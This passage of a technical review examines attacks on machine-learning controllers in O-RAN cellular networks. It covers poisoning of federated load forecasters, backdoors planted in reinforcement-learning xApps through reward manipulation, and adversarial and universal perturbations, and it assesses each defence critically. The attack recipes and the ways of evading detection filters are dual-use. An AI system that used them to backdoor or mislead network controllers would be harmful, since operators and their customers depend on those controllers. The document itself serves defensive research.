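| 30% | 5.99–100 | 100 (cap) |
| 40% | 100 (cap) | 100 (cap) |

At 10%, the forecast is about a fifth worse than normal, which an operator might attribute to drift. The jump at 20% is surprising because a minority cannot push the median of any parameter outside the range of the honest values in a single round. The collapse probably builds up over many rounds, as honest stations start each round from a model that is already wrong.

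Zhang and colleagues also propose a defence, which discards values outside a percentile range for each parameter and takes a weighted average of the rest. They describe it as stable across attacks, but it held the error at about 0.21 only against the five older ones. Against the fake stations the error was 72.383, more than 300 times the normal level, which made the forecast too inaccurate for an operator to plan capacity with.

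The range of values kept also matters. When a fifth of the stations were hostile, keeping values between the 20th and 80th percentiles worked against all five older attacks, but keeping the 10th to 90th let four of them raise the error to the cap. The operator has to trim at least the attacker's share from each end without knowing what that share is, and trimming more discards more honest data.

The larger errors in this study need caution. Zhang and colleagues report a mean absolute error of 72.383 and a mean squared error of 27.528. For one set of forecasts, the mean squared error cannot be smaller than the square of the mean absolute error, which here is about 5,239, so the two figures cannot be on the same scale. The normal errors and the small ones in the table pass this check. The pattern is therefore more believable than the exact size of any collapse in accuracy.

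To get that many stations into the training, an attacker could use fake ones, which Zhang and colleagues argue are cheaper than compromised real ones because open-source software can emulate them. But a fake station that can fool a phone into connecting would still have to enrol in the operator's training scheme, and O-RAN's certificates should prevent that. In their tests, the share of hostile stations mattered but the total number of stations did not, so an attacker would need around 2,000 hostile stations in a network of 10,000. An attacker could more plausibly reach that share by compromising a supplier whose software runs in a fifth of the network than by enrolling 2,000 fake stations.

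The experiment tested only the poisoned model's forecasts. The model was not connected to a controller, so the experiment provides no figures for dropped calls, congestion or wasted energy.

### What a defence costs

When the training data is stored in one place, the operator can split it up. Deep Partition Aggregation assigns each record to one of k groups by a fixed calculation on its contents, trains a separate model on each group and lets the models vote. A false record can then corrupt only one vote. In *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks*, Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much electricity this protection uses.

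Despite the title, they trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and ran everything on desktop computers. With 15 groups, accuracy stayed at around 80%. The attacker's chosen images fooled the vote less than 1% of the time when up to 15% of the data was poisoned, and 28% of the time when 40% was. More groups made the vote harder to fool but left each model with less training data, and accuracy fell to about 50% with 500 groups.

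The amount of poison had no clear effect on energy use. Going from 15 groups to 500 added more than 200 watt-hours, an increase of over 10%, which suggests that a run takes around 2 kilowatt-hours. No operator would choose the 500-group setting, because its accuracy was 50%. Losada and colleagues did not report the energy used by a single undefended model, so the energy added by the defence itself is still unknown. An operator would use that extra energy at every retraining, and every prediction would require running 15 models instead of one, which is a problem for an xApp with a fraction of a second to decide.

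The protection would also be weaker for load forecasting, because a forecaster's training examples overlap, while photographs are separate records. The false hour that appears in 25 examples would end up in many of the 15 groups and could corrupt most of the votes. To ensure that each record affects only one vote, the operator would have to split the data by cell or by well-separated periods, and each model would then learn from only some of the network's cells or seasons.

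## Backdoors in controllers trained by reinforcement learning

A reinforcement-learning controller learns from the rewards that follow its actions, rather than from records of past events as a load forecaster does. An attacker who can change those rewards during training can teach the controller a backdoor, which is a second rule alongside the one the operator wants. The controller behaves normally except when a chosen pattern, called the trigger, appears in the measurements. It then takes an action that the attacker picked in advance.

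### Tying a trigger to an action

Training produces a stream of records, each with a state, an action and a reward. In a small share of them, the attacker writes the trigger into the state, then raises the reward if the controller took the target action and lowers it otherwise. Some attacks also override the action. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) argues that overriding actions is unnecessary and easier to detect than changing only states and rewards.

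They define success with two quantities. Let s be a state without the trigger, δ(s) the same state with the trigger added, a⁺ the target action, π⁺ the poisoned controller, and π a controller trained without poisoning.

- **Attack success rate** is the average over s of π⁺(δ(s), a⁺), the probability that the poisoned controller takes the target action when the trigger is present.
- **Loss of normal performance** is the average over s of |V(s; π⁺) − V(s; π)|. V is the total future reward a controller can expect from s in the unaltered network, with each later step discounted by a factor γ.

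The attacker wants the first to be close to 1 and the second close to 0. Earlier attacks used fixed reward changes, which can miss either goal. Suppose the attacker sets the reward to +1 for the target action and −1 for any other, and the target action is to give a slice too little capacity. If the resulting queue later reduces the controller's reward by 5, the controller does better to choose another action and accept the −1. A bigger bonus may make the target action worthwhile, but then the controller may learn to steer the network towards states where it can collect the bonus, and do its normal work less well. Rathbun and colleagues constructed two small decision problems in which fixed changes fail however large they are.

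Their own attack adjusts the reward to the situation. In a triggered state, the reward becomes

r′ = 1[a = a⁺] − γV(s′)

The first term is 1 for the target action and 0 for any other, and s′ is the state that follows. The second term cancels the value of future rewards, so they don't affect which action is best for the controller. The attack also corrects the reward for the previous step, so that reaching a state with the trigger is worth the same as reaching it without.

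Rathbun and colleagues prove that the best possible controller under these altered rewards always takes the target action when the trigger is present, and is also the best possible controller for the unaltered network. The proof assumes that triggered states never occur naturally, and it applies to an optimal controller, which real training only approximates. The attacker does not know V exactly and estimates it from the rest of the episode (one complete training run through the task), so the attacker can make the changes only after the episode ends. Some corrections may be large enough for the operator to notice as outliers.

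### Why acceptance tests miss it

Before deploying an xApp, an operator would typically run it in a test cell and compare its throughput and delay with those of the existing controller. This test won't reveal a well-made backdoor if the trigger never appears, because the controller performs well without it. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, trained one clean and one backdoored controller to cross a grid in a simple game. Over 1,000 episodes without the trigger, both succeeded about 95% of the time.

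Inspecting the software does little to reveal a backdoor. A reviewer might find the hidden rule if the supplier wrote it into the xApp's ordinary code, but in a neural network the rule is spread over thousands of parameters. The supplier may also deliver the xApp as a sealed program that the operator can run but not open.

### A slicing xApp with a backdoor

*How to Poison an xApp* (Lacava, Maxenti and colleagues, 2025) tested such a backdoor in a controller that divides a cell's capacity among three network slices: mobile broadband, machine-type devices and traffic that needs very low delay. The controller chooses among 21 ways of splitting the cell's 50 resource blocks, and each slice gets between 3 and 42 blocks. Its reward depends on the ratio of the blocks each slice receives to the blocks that slice's users need. The controller is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64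 units. It learns by proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm that limits how much each update changes the controller.

The training data came from Colosseum, a large wireless network emulator. It covers 73 hours of operation with seven base stations and 42 users, and contains 35.5 million observations after cleaning. Lacava and colleagues trained the controller offline on this data, as O-RAN requires.

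The assumed attacker is a supplier who trains the xApp and offers it in a marketplace. The backdoor is meant to harm a competitor's customers by giving the broadband slice, which needs the most capacity, only 3 blocks. To activate it, someone has to feed the trigger to the running xApp, either by tampering with the measurements on the E2 interface or by writing to the SDL.

They tried two triggers. The first is a report of 19 connected users together with a power headroom of 15 (headroom measures how much transmit power a phone has in reserve). Both values lie within the range of the recorded data, where user counts run from 1 to 20 and headroom is either 0 or 31, but neither value occurs in it. An operator could therefore replay all 35.5 million observations without presenting the trigger. A filter that checks only minimum and maximum values would let the trigger through. A filter that accepts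 only values found in the data would catch it, but would also flag the first legitimate report of 19 users.

The second trigger uses negative values for the data waiting to be sent, the throughput and the number of packets. Such values are physically impossible, so even a basic check would catch them. The table gives the attack success rate for each trigger with the SleeperNets method.

| Share of training observations altered | 19 users and headroom of 15 | Impossible values |
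|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 1% | 90.4% | 91.2% |
| 10% | 91.6% | 90.7% |
| 25% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

A controller choosing at random among the 21 splits would hit the target 4.8% of the time, so the backdoor failed completely at the 0.5% and 25% settings. TrojDRL, an older attack with fixed reward changes, averaged under 1% at every setting. The plausible trigger worked as well as the impossible one, so an attacker can choose values that pass a range check without weakening the attack.

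Lacava and colleagues suggest two explanations for the odd failure at 25%. The controller may have learned to ignore measurements that no longer matched the rewards, or the altered rewards may have dominated training until it always gave the slice 3 blocks. The second explanation fits the numbers poorly, because a controller that always takes the target action would also take it when the trigger is present and score close to 100%. They leave open how to balance the amount of poisoning against the size of the reward changes.

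They then ran the poisoned xApp on a near-real-time RIC in Colosseum, connected to a software base station with one phone downloading data. The controller had been trained with the plausible trigger and 10% of observations altered. For the first 21 seconds, the broadband slice received about 30 blocks on average. Once the trigger appeared, the allocation dropped to 3 blocks, and the phone's throughput fell by 87% on average. The allocation occasionally jumped back up because about one in eleven triggered readings failed to set off the backdoor.

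The 87% mostly reflects the attacker's choice of action, since going from 30 blocks to 3 is a 90% cut. The more important finding is that the backdoor still worked after the move from recorded data to a working control loop. Only one phone was connected, so the test did not measure the effect on a busy cell or on users of the other slices. Having a single phone also made the trigger easy to detect, because the altered measurements showed 19 users in a cell that served one. Comparing that figure with the number of active sessions in the core would have revealed the mismatch.

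Lacava and colleagues do not compare the poisoned controller with one trained on clean data. Their experiment therefore measures attack success well, but not how much the poisoning reduces normal performance. They also stopped training after a fixed number of episodes, so the controller may not have reached its best performance.

The share of altered data matters little to a supplier who controls the entire training process, but more to an intruder who wants to leave few traces in somebody else's training system. The intruder also needs access to the training run itself, because SleeperNets recalculates rewards after each episode. Adding some false records to a public dataset would probably not be enough.

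### Cleaning the measurements before the xApp sees them

An operator who suspects a purchased xApp but cannot inspect or retrain it can still control its inputs. *ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) places a filter between the measurements and the xApp. The filter relies on the tendency of network measurements to move together. When signal quality drops, for example, throughput usually drops and the error rate rises. Clean readings therefore occupy only a small part of the space of possible readings.

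The filter looks at eight KPMs over the last 20 time steps, which makes 160 numbers per window. From clean windows, it calculates the average μ and the 20 directions in which the windows vary most, using singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding such directions. These directions form the columns of a matrix U. For each new window s, the filter then computes

ŝ = μ + UUᵀ(s − μ)  and  ρ = ‖s − ŝ‖

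Here ŝ is the part of the window that fits the normal directions, and the xApp receives only this part. The residual ρ is the size of the part the filter removed, and the filter raises an alert when ρ is unusually large.

For example, suppose a controller takes two measurements, signal quality and throughput, which are always equal in clean data when put on a common scale. All clean readings then lie on a diagonal line. A trigger that adds 1 to the first measurement and subtracts 1 from the second turns the reading (2, 2) into (3, 1). The nearest point on the line is (2, 2), so the filter restores the original reading, and the residual of about 1.4 reveals the trigger. But if the trigger subtracts 2 from both measurements, the reading becomes (0, 0), which is also on the line, so the filter passes it on unchanged with a residual of zero.

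Uddin and colleagues set the alert threshold so that 1% of clean windows exceed it. An xApp that makes four decisions a second would produce more than two false alerts a minute, though they would tend to come in bursts because neighbouring windows overlap.

They tested the filter on Colosseum data with four ways of planting a backdoor. Besides SleeperNets and TrojDRL, they used BadRL, which poisons only the steps where the choice of action matters most, and Q-Incept, which inserts invented records into the controller's store of past experience. In the main test, the filter restored 100% of the reward lost to the attack and cut the attack success rate by at least 99.5%. The residual separated triggered windows from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.98 to 1.00. AUROC is the probability that a random triggered window scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing would give 0.5.

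These figures describe a favourable case, because Uddin and colleagues built the triggers from only the part of each alteration that lies outside the normal directions, which is the part the filter removes. They then repeated the test with the full alterations, which lower the throughput and raise the error rate together, as a poor connection would. The next table shows how much of the lost reward the filter recovered. It also includes an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses and reconstructs its input, trained only on clean windows.

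| Attack | Size of the part outside the normal directions, relative to the whole trigger | Recovered by the filter | Recovered by the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

For the last three attacks, the AUROC of the residual fell to between 0.52 and 0.62. With TrojDRL, triggered windows often looked more normal than clean ones. A small neural network still separated triggered from clean windows perfectly, but it appears to have been trained on labelled examples of the trigger, which an operator would not have.

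The autoencoder looks like the better defence, but the experiment has a weakness that affects both. The test controller has only two actions, one normal and one harmful, and the normal action is always right. A filter that replaced every window with the same average reading would probably have scored just as well, even though it would make a real slicing controller useless. When Uddin and colleagues estimated the normal directions from data in which 10% of windows contained triggers, the directions changed by an average of about 79 degrees, yet recovery in the favourable case stayed at 100%, which supports this suspicion. The filter needs a test on a controller whose best action changes with the measurements, like the one with 21 splits.

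The same weakness makes it unclear how much clean data the filter needs. Uddin and colleagues used 2,048 clean windows, which an operator could collect by running the xApp in a test cell with no attacker present. They also report full recovery with as few as eight, but call them states in one place and episodes in another. Eight single windows cannot define 20 directions, and the good result may again come from the easy task. The data must be clean when the trigger resembles normal traffic. With 10% contamination, recovery from the full BadRL trigger fell from 99.9% to zero because the filter had learned to treat the trigger as normal.

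The filter should be fast enough, since it needs only about 6,400 multiplications per decision and the server has at least 10 milliseconds available. However, Uddin and colleagues have not timed it on a working RIC, and they give no timing for the autoencoder.

### Triggers designed to look normal

Uddin and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the filter and adapts to it. The full alterations suggest that such an attacker would choose a trigger that follows the normal relationships between measurements. Vyas and colleagues had already demonstrated this kind of attack in 2024 against the method by Bharti and colleagues on which ORAN-DEFEND builds. In the Atari game Breakout, that method removed a trigger that was a white square in the corner of the screen. When Vyas and colleagues used a missing brick in the wall as the trigger instead, the filter left it in place and the backdoor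 kept working.

One proposed detector examines the controller's internal activations, the numbers that its artificial neurons produce as it processes an input. A trigger that looks ordinary on the screen may still be detectable there, because it has to change the activations somewhere in the network to cause a different decision. The detector records the usual activation range of 64 neurons over 10,000 clean episodes, then counts how many activations fall outside it. In the grid game, the best of nine versions flagged 92% of episodes with a trigger and 3% of those without.

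This detector would be hard to use on a purchased xApp, because the operator needs access to the internals of its neural network. It requires little computation, but it evaluates whole episodes, so the harmful action may come before the alert. Vyas and colleagues did not test it on network control or against an attacker who trains the backdoor to keep the activations within their usual range. A supplier with full control over training could attempt such an attack.

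### Searching for the trigger in a simulator

*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) tries to find the trigger before an attacker uses it. The method needs neither clean data nor access to the controller's parameters, but it must run the controller many times in a simulator.

Their network experiment also uses a different kind of trigger. The controller assigns phones to cells and sets transmission power, and the trigger is a sequence of signal measurements from one hostile phone. The attacker therefore needs no access to the E2 interface or the SDL once the backdoor is in place. The search works as follows:

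1. It tries a sequence of behaviour for the hostile phone in the simulator and measures how much reward the controller loses.
2. It tries more sequences, some of them close to the most harmful one so far and others at random. A tree keeps track of the results, so that the search can build on a promising first step.
3. It replays the most harmful sequences to confirm that they reliably set off bad behaviour. In the network test, this meant that a previously stable phone lost its connection.

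Chen and colleagues gave each search up to 1,000 simulated episodes and compared it with PolicyCleanse, an earlier method that trains a second model to look for triggers. The table shows how often each method found a working trigger.

| How readily the backdoor responds to its trigger | Plan2Cleanse | PolicyCleanse | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always | 93.6% | 94.9% | 1.3% |
| Sometimes | 90.6% | 48.4% | 2.0% |
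| Rarely | 73.5% | 12.1% | 1.5% |

The random search shows why arbitrary inputs are a poor acceptance test for an xApp. Plan2Cleanse found no triggers in clean controllers, which suggests it was not simply detecting ordinary weaknesses. The triggers it found in backdoored controllers also resembled the planted ones more closely than normal behaviour did.

Once the controller is in use, a second part of the method checks for behaviour close to a known trigger. When it finds a match, it simulates several alternative actions and replaces the controller's choice with the best one. In the simulated network, this kept the average data rate above 11.5 gigabytes per second, compared with 12.1 for a clean controller. Both rates are much higher than a real cell's, so the simulator is far from realistic.

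Each replacement took 26.1 milliseconds on average on a desktop computer with a graphics card. Chen and colleagues describe this as well within the near-real-time range of 10 milliseconds to 1 second. That would be fast enough for an xApp that decides every 250 milliseconds, but too slow for one that decides every 10. The time covers only 50 steps of a simple simulator, and a detailed digital twin of an operator's network would probably take longer. The search does not have to be this fast, because an operator can run it for days before deployment.

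Neither method has been tested on the other's triggers. Lacava and colleagues' trigger changes stored or transmitted measurements, including the number of users in a cell, which a single phone cannot set. Plan2Cleanse would have to search over changes to those measurements to find the trigger. It did a similar search on images in Atari games, but Chen and colleagues have not tried it with network data.

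Chen and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the search either. They accept that it can miss rare triggers, and in the network tests it looked only ten steps ahead, so it might miss a longer sequence. The search looks for drops in total reward, which might barely change if a backdoor gives one customer slightly better service and everyone else worse service. They point out that an operator can define other signs of harm to search for, but the operator would then have to guess what the attacker wants.

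## Adversarial inputs written into the controller's stored data

An attacker has to plant a backdoor during training, but can mislead a finished model by altering the measurements it reads. In the near-real-time RIC, a malicious xApp can do this to another xApp if it has permission to write to the shared database. The attacker must find a change that looks like normal data but still flips the model's decision.

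### Finding the most harmful small change

An adversarial input is an altered input x + δ for which

f(x + δ; θ) ≠ f(x; θ)  and  ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the largest change to any single number in the input, and ε, the attacker's budget, is the limit on that change. These conditions describe an attacker who will accept any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, f(x + δ; θ) must equal one particular wrong answer. The two goals differ only if the model has more than two possible answers.

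The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) finds such a change in one step. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, and moves the parameters so that the loss falls. FGSM uses the gradient with respect to the input, and moves the input so that the loss rises:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ; x, y))

L(θ; x, y) is the loss on this one input, and y is the correct answer. The sign is +1 or −1 for each number in the input, so every number changes by the full ε, and the gradient determines only whether it goes up or down.

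Suppose a simple detector calculates a score from three measurements, using weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 and an offset of −0.5, and reports interference when the score is above zero. For the input (0.5, 0.4, 0.2) the score is

2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 = +0.2

so the detector reports interference. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 shifts each measurement against the sign of its weight, which gives (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). The score becomes

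2 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.15

and the detector reports no interference. No measurement moved by more than 0.1, but the score moved by 0.35 because all three changes pushed it the same way. There are eight ways to shift three measurements up or down by 0.1, and only two of them flip this decision.

The advantage of well-chosen changes over random noise grows with the number of inputs. If all the weights are the same size, n well-chosen changes move the score about √n times as far as n random ones typically do. That is a factor of about 8 for 60 inputs and 128 for a 128-by-128-pixel picture.

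One step is enough for a detector that adds up weighted measurements. In a neural network the gradient changes as the input moves, so a single long step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several short ones:

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ; xₖ, y)))

PGD starts from the original input, α is the step size, and "clip" keeps every number within ε of its original value. PGD usually does more damage than FGSM for the same ε, but it needs a new gradient calculation at every step.

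### The first malicious xApps

In 2023, *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN* tested both methods on an xApp that identifies radio interference from pictures of how the received signal's energy varies over time and frequency. If the xApp reports a chirp, which sweeps across frequencies, the base station switches to a more robust transmission format. If it reports a steady tone, the base station moves to another frequency, and if it reports a clean signal, the base station does nothing. The malicious xApp had complete information about the target's neural network and altered the pictures in the shared database.

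On simulated 5G signals, the target model was 99.9% accurate before the attack. PGD with 20 steps and a budget of 0.04, which allowed each pixel to change by up to 4%, reduced its accuracy to zero. FGSM reduced it only to about 33%, the same as guessing among three categories, and a larger budget made no difference.

The experiment also linked the xApp to a simulated 5G network, where average capacity fell. The attack often made the xApp report chirps wrongly, so the base station changed its transmission format when it should have changed frequency or done nothing. The loss of capacity was measured only in this simulation.

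A year later, *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN* moved the attack to real radio equipment, with one base station, one user device and a jammer. This xApp had only two possible outputs, interference or no interference. When it reported interference, the base station adapted its transmission format to the conditions; otherwise it used the fastest format. One version of the xApp took spectrograms as input, pictures of the signal like those in the earlier experiment. The other took 60 numbers, the values of four KPMs over 15 time windows.

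With a budget of 0.1, accuracy fell from 98% to 0% for the spectrogram version and from 97.9% to 3.7% for the KPM version. The study's explanation for the larger drop is that a spectrogram contains more values, which fits the √n argument above. On the testbed, throughput fell and more data blocks arrived with errors.

The 0% accuracy must come either from testing jammed inputs alone or from an attack that flipped both answers. The attacker's stated aim was to make the xApp report "no interference". If the attack achieved that for every input in a test set that was half clean, accuracy would be 50%, because the answers for the clean half would still be right.

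The malicious xApp does little harm by itself in this set-up. It hides a jammer from the base station, so the attacker needs a transmitter near the cell as well as an application inside the RIC. The study used a high-power jammer so that a missed detection would have a clear effect on the network.

### An attack without access to the model

Both experiments assumed a white-box attacker. Gajjar and colleagues dropped that assumption in December 2025 and attacked the same kind of interference xApp, along with an energy-saving rApp. Their attacker cannot see the target's structure, parameters or training data, and Gajjar and colleagues also rule out sending it queries. The malicious application can only watch what the target reads and what it decides, and then alter what it reads next. The attack has four stages:

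1. The malicious application records the target's inputs and decisions.
2. The attacker trains several neural networks of different designs on this record, and keeps the one that best reproduces the target's decisions on inputs held back from training. This is the surrogate model.
3. The attacker calculates an alteration that misleads the surrogate, whose gradients are fully available.
4. The malicious application adds the alteration to the target's stored inputs.

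The last stage works only if the surrogate and the target make similar mistakes. They often do, because both have learned to separate the same kinds of data. Copying a model also threatens the vendor's intellectual property and possibly the privacy of the training data.

For the spectrogram version of the xApp, the attacker recorded 3,000 inputs, half of them with interference. The best surrogate was DenseNet, a large image-recognition network, which matched the target's output 99.6% of the time, compared with 82.8% for MobileNet, a smaller network.

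### Why one precomputed alteration works better

An attacker who calculates a new alteration for each input has to finish before the xApp reads it. With FGSM, the fastest method, this took about 4 seconds per spectrogram using DenseNet, so 87.5% of spectrograms reached the xApp unaltered. Using MobileNet, it took 1.4 seconds, and 64.5% were unaltered. These figures are consistent with a new spectrogram arriving every half-second, since eight would arrive in 4 seconds and the attacker would alter one of them. At that rate, recording the 3,000 inputs for the surrogate would take only about 25 minutes.

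This delay is not a reliable protection for operators. The white-box attacker of 2024 also calculated a separate change for each input and still harmed the network, because the target's neural network was small. In that experiment, FGSM did slightly more harm than five-step PGD, probably because PGD took longer to alter the newest data. A faster computer or a smaller surrogate would also shorten the black-box attacker's delay.

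Gajjar and colleagues avoid the delay with a universal perturbation, a single alteration u that works on most inputs:

‖u‖ ≤ ε  and  Pr(f(x + u; θ) ≠ f(x; θ)) ≥ 1 − ζ

Pr is the probability over the inputs the model normally receives, and ζ is the share of failures the attacker will accept. In the three-measurement example, the shift (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1) lowers every score by 0.35, so it hides any interference that scored between 0 and 0.35, whatever the individual measurements were.

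For a neural network, the attacker builds u by going through the recorded inputs. Whenever u fails to change the surrogate's output for one of them, the attacker calculates the smallest extra change that would, adds it to u, and trims the result back to the budget. The attacker repeats this until u changes the output for enough of the recorded inputs. All the slow calculation is done in advance, so the malicious xApp only has to add u to each new input.

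The table gives the target's accuracy under attack.

| Budget ε | New FGSM change per input (DenseNet) | Universal perturbation (DenseNet) | Universal perturbation (MobileNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 91.8% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| 0.1 | 87.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| 0.2 | 66.2% | 89.2% | 92.7% |
| 0.3 | 39.8% | 74.5% | 84.7% |
| 0.5 | 22.1% | 37.3% | 59.8% |

The per-input column does not account for the delay, so it shows what an attacker with unlimited time could achieve. At the largest budget, a perturbation calculated on a surrogate with the target's own design left accuracy at 35.8%, and the DenseNet perturbation did almost as well. A surrogate that agreed closely with the target did not always produce a strong universal perturbation. One based on ResNet, another image-recognition network, agreed with the target 98.8% of the time, but its perturbation left accuracy at 76.4% at the largest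 budget, compared with 59.8% for MobileNet's.

On the radio testbed, the universal perturbation led the xApp to miss the jammer. The base station kept a fixed transmission format, block errors rose and throughput fell. The per-input attack varied in effect because the xApp sometimes read a spectrogram before the attacker had altered it. Gajjar and colleagues used MobileNet as the surrogate for this test because DenseNet was too slow. Speed matters for the per-input attack, but hardly for a perturbation computed in advance. The paper does not state the budget for the radio test, so readers can't match the network losses to a row in the table.

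### Is a budget of 0.5 small?

The headline accuracy of 37.3% requires a budget of 0.5, and how large a change that is depends on the scale of the pixels. Gajjar and colleagues do not state the scale, but their results suggest that it runs from 0 to 1. FGSM changes every pixel by the full budget unless the pixel reaches the end of its range. The reported average change was 0.050 with a budget of 0.05 but only 0.413 with a budget of 0.5, as one would expect if many pixels had reached 0 or 1.

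On that scale, 0.5 is half the range from black to white, enough to turn a mid-grey pixel completely black. In the 2024 experiment, people could already see the difference at a budget of 0.03. Gajjar and colleagues show a spectrogram that fooled the xApp with a budget of only 0.05, using a universal perturbation from MobileNet, but the xApp was still 99.3% accurate at that budget, so such successes were rare.

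The average change supports their claim better than the maximum change does. Most pixels changed by much less than the maximum, and the universal DenseNet perturbation with a budget of 0.5 changed them by 0.159 on average. The per-input attack with a budget of 0.2 changed them by 0.194 on average but left the xApp 66.2% accurate. The universal perturbation therefore did more damage with a smaller average change.

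Nobody in a network operations centre looks at each spectrogram, so it matters more whether software could detect the change than whether people could see it. A universal perturbation is vulnerable to such detection because the attacker adds the same pattern every time. When an operator averages many spectrograms, ordinary variation tends to cancel out, while the fixed pattern stays. Gajjar and colleagues did not test this kind of check.

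The perturbation may also not work for long, because an xApp's vendor may update the model often and a new version may place its decision boundaries differently. The attacker would then have to record new decisions and train another surrogate. The experiments do not show how much of the effect would survive an update.

### Switching off cells through an rApp

The energy-saving rApp makes decisions more slowly, which gives the attacker more time. Its model reads the share of resource blocks in use over the previous 12 periods in one coverage cell, two capacity cells and their neighbours. It then chooses one of six actions, which switch the first capacity cell, the second or both on or off. An attacker who wants to overload the network gains most from one of these actions, so Gajjar and colleagues used a targeted universal perturbation. They built it in the same way, except that each extra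 change has to push the surrogate towards the action the attacker wants.

Gajjar and colleagues trained and attacked the model on 40 days of load data from a real city network. With MobileNet as the surrogate and a budget of 0.5, the rApp chose the attacker's action 68.8% of the time and some wrong action 90.0% of the time. With a budget of 0.1, the figures were 14.6% and 25.2%. A larger budget did not always help the attacker. With DenseNet as the surrogate, the targeted success rate was zero at 0.2, 44.6% at 0.3 and 32.4% at 0.5. The researchers attribute such drops to altered values reaching the limit of the permitted range, which distorts the pattern.

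If load also runs from 0 to 1 here, a budget of 0.5 lets the attacker report a cell that is 90% full as 40% full. A fixed rule that switches off cells below some load could easily make the same mistake, so much of the attack's success at 0.5 may not depend on machine learning. The results at 0.1 are better evidence of a weakness in the learned model. At that budget, the attacker made the controller take the chosen action about one time in seven.

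To measure the effect on users, the researchers ran the rApp on a commercial emulator with three coverage cells and six capacity cells. Each coverage cell served 10 devices, and the number in the capacity cells varied between 0 and 55. At the busiest time, the attack made the rApp switch off two capacity cells. Their users moved to the coverage cell underneath, which became overloaded, and downlink throughput dropped suddenly.

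How long the damage would last depends on what turns the cells back on. This rApp uses the same model to reactivate them, so continued tampering could keep them off. In the *ONDT* system, a separate rule reactivates a cell when users' throughput falls too low.

A precomputed universal perturbation also makes it easier to attack many cells, because applying it takes almost no time. PGD with DenseNet achieved the highest targeted success rate, but took almost 30 minutes to alter 500 inputs. If the rApp made a decision every 15 minutes, an attacker using the same computer could alter about 250 inputs between decisions.

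### Training a model to resist

Adversarial training includes altered inputs in the training data, labelled with their correct answers. In its full form, it looks for the parameters that minimize the loss under the worst permitted change to each example:

min over θ of (1/N) Σ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

The defender solves the outer minimization against an attacker who solves the inner maximization. Solving both repeatedly during training takes a lot of computation, so defenders often generate a fixed set of altered examples in advance. For the interference xApp, Gajjar and colleagues made seven altered copies of each of 1,500 clean spectrograms, with budgets from 0.02 to 0.5, and trained the model on all 12,000 clean and altered spectrograms. The trained model runs as fast as before, which matters for an xApp.

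Defensive distillation uses two models of the same design, a "teacher" and a "student". A classifier gives each category i a raw score zᵢ and converts the scores into probabilities:

Pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is called the temperature. Suppose the raw scores for "interference" and "no interference" are 4 and 0. At T = 1 the probabilities are 98% and 2%, but at T = 20 they are 55% and 45%. The defender trains the teacher at a high temperature, then trains the student to match both the teacher's softer probabilities and the correct answers. The operator deploys the student, which is meant to have a smoother boundary between the categories and weaker gradients for an attacker to follow.

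The two studies of the interference xApp rank these defences in opposite orders. *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN* (2024) reports that distillation outperformed adversarial training, restoring accuracy to 96% for spectrograms and 98.3% for KPMs at a budget of 0.1. But the adversarial training used only examples with a budget of 0.02, so the model faced attacks up to five times as large as those it had trained on.

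Gajjar and colleagues found adversarial training a stronger defence than distillation for this xApp. Adversarial training raised the average change per pixel that their attack needed by 0.16, while distillation raised it by only 0.05. They suggest that distillation failed because the attacker takes gradients from the surrogate, so weakening the real model's gradients does not help much. Weakened gradients may also explain the good result in 2024, because FGSM and PGD can fail against a model with very weak gradients even when a small change to the input would be harmful.

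An average change of 0.35 was enough to defeat both defences. In later slides, Gajjar and colleagues conclude that the defences provide "only partial protection", which is accurate but understates the benefit of adversarial training. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.35 is more than a third of the full range, so the attacker had to change much of the picture to defeat adversarial training.

The results for the energy-saving rApp were less clear. Adversarial training generally reduced targeted attacks more, but distillation did better at small budgets. The test favoured adversarial training because Gajjar and colleagues generated the training examples with DenseNet, the same surrogate that the attacker used. A real operator would not know which surrogate an attacker would use. *ML-Enabled Open RAN* warns that a model can overfit to the attacks in its training set and become weaker against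 new ones, and that the extra computation may be too much for RAN equipment.

Lu and colleagues point to certified robustness as a complementary approach. A certificate is a proof that no change within a given limit, even from an attack nobody has tried, can flip the decision. In the three-measurement example, the score is 0.2 and the sizes of the weights add up to 3.5, so changing each measurement by less than 0.2/3.5, or about 0.057, cannot flip the decision. These limits are much harder to calculate for a neural network and are often too small to be useful.

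### "KPI poisoning" and checking reports on arrival

An operator can also try to catch false measurements before any model uses them. "KPI poisoning", which Alimohammadi and colleagues presented at a conference in October 2024, is mainly about this kind of detection. The attack targets a system already in use, so it is not data poisoning, despite the name.

Alimohammadi and colleagues emulated 50 devices and three base stations for three hours and recorded six measurements per device every second, including throughput and the number of resource blocks in use. For some devices, they calculated the average and spread of the real readings, multiplied both by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5, and replaced the readings with random values from the new distribution. These false values are not adversarial inputs, because they do not depend on any model.

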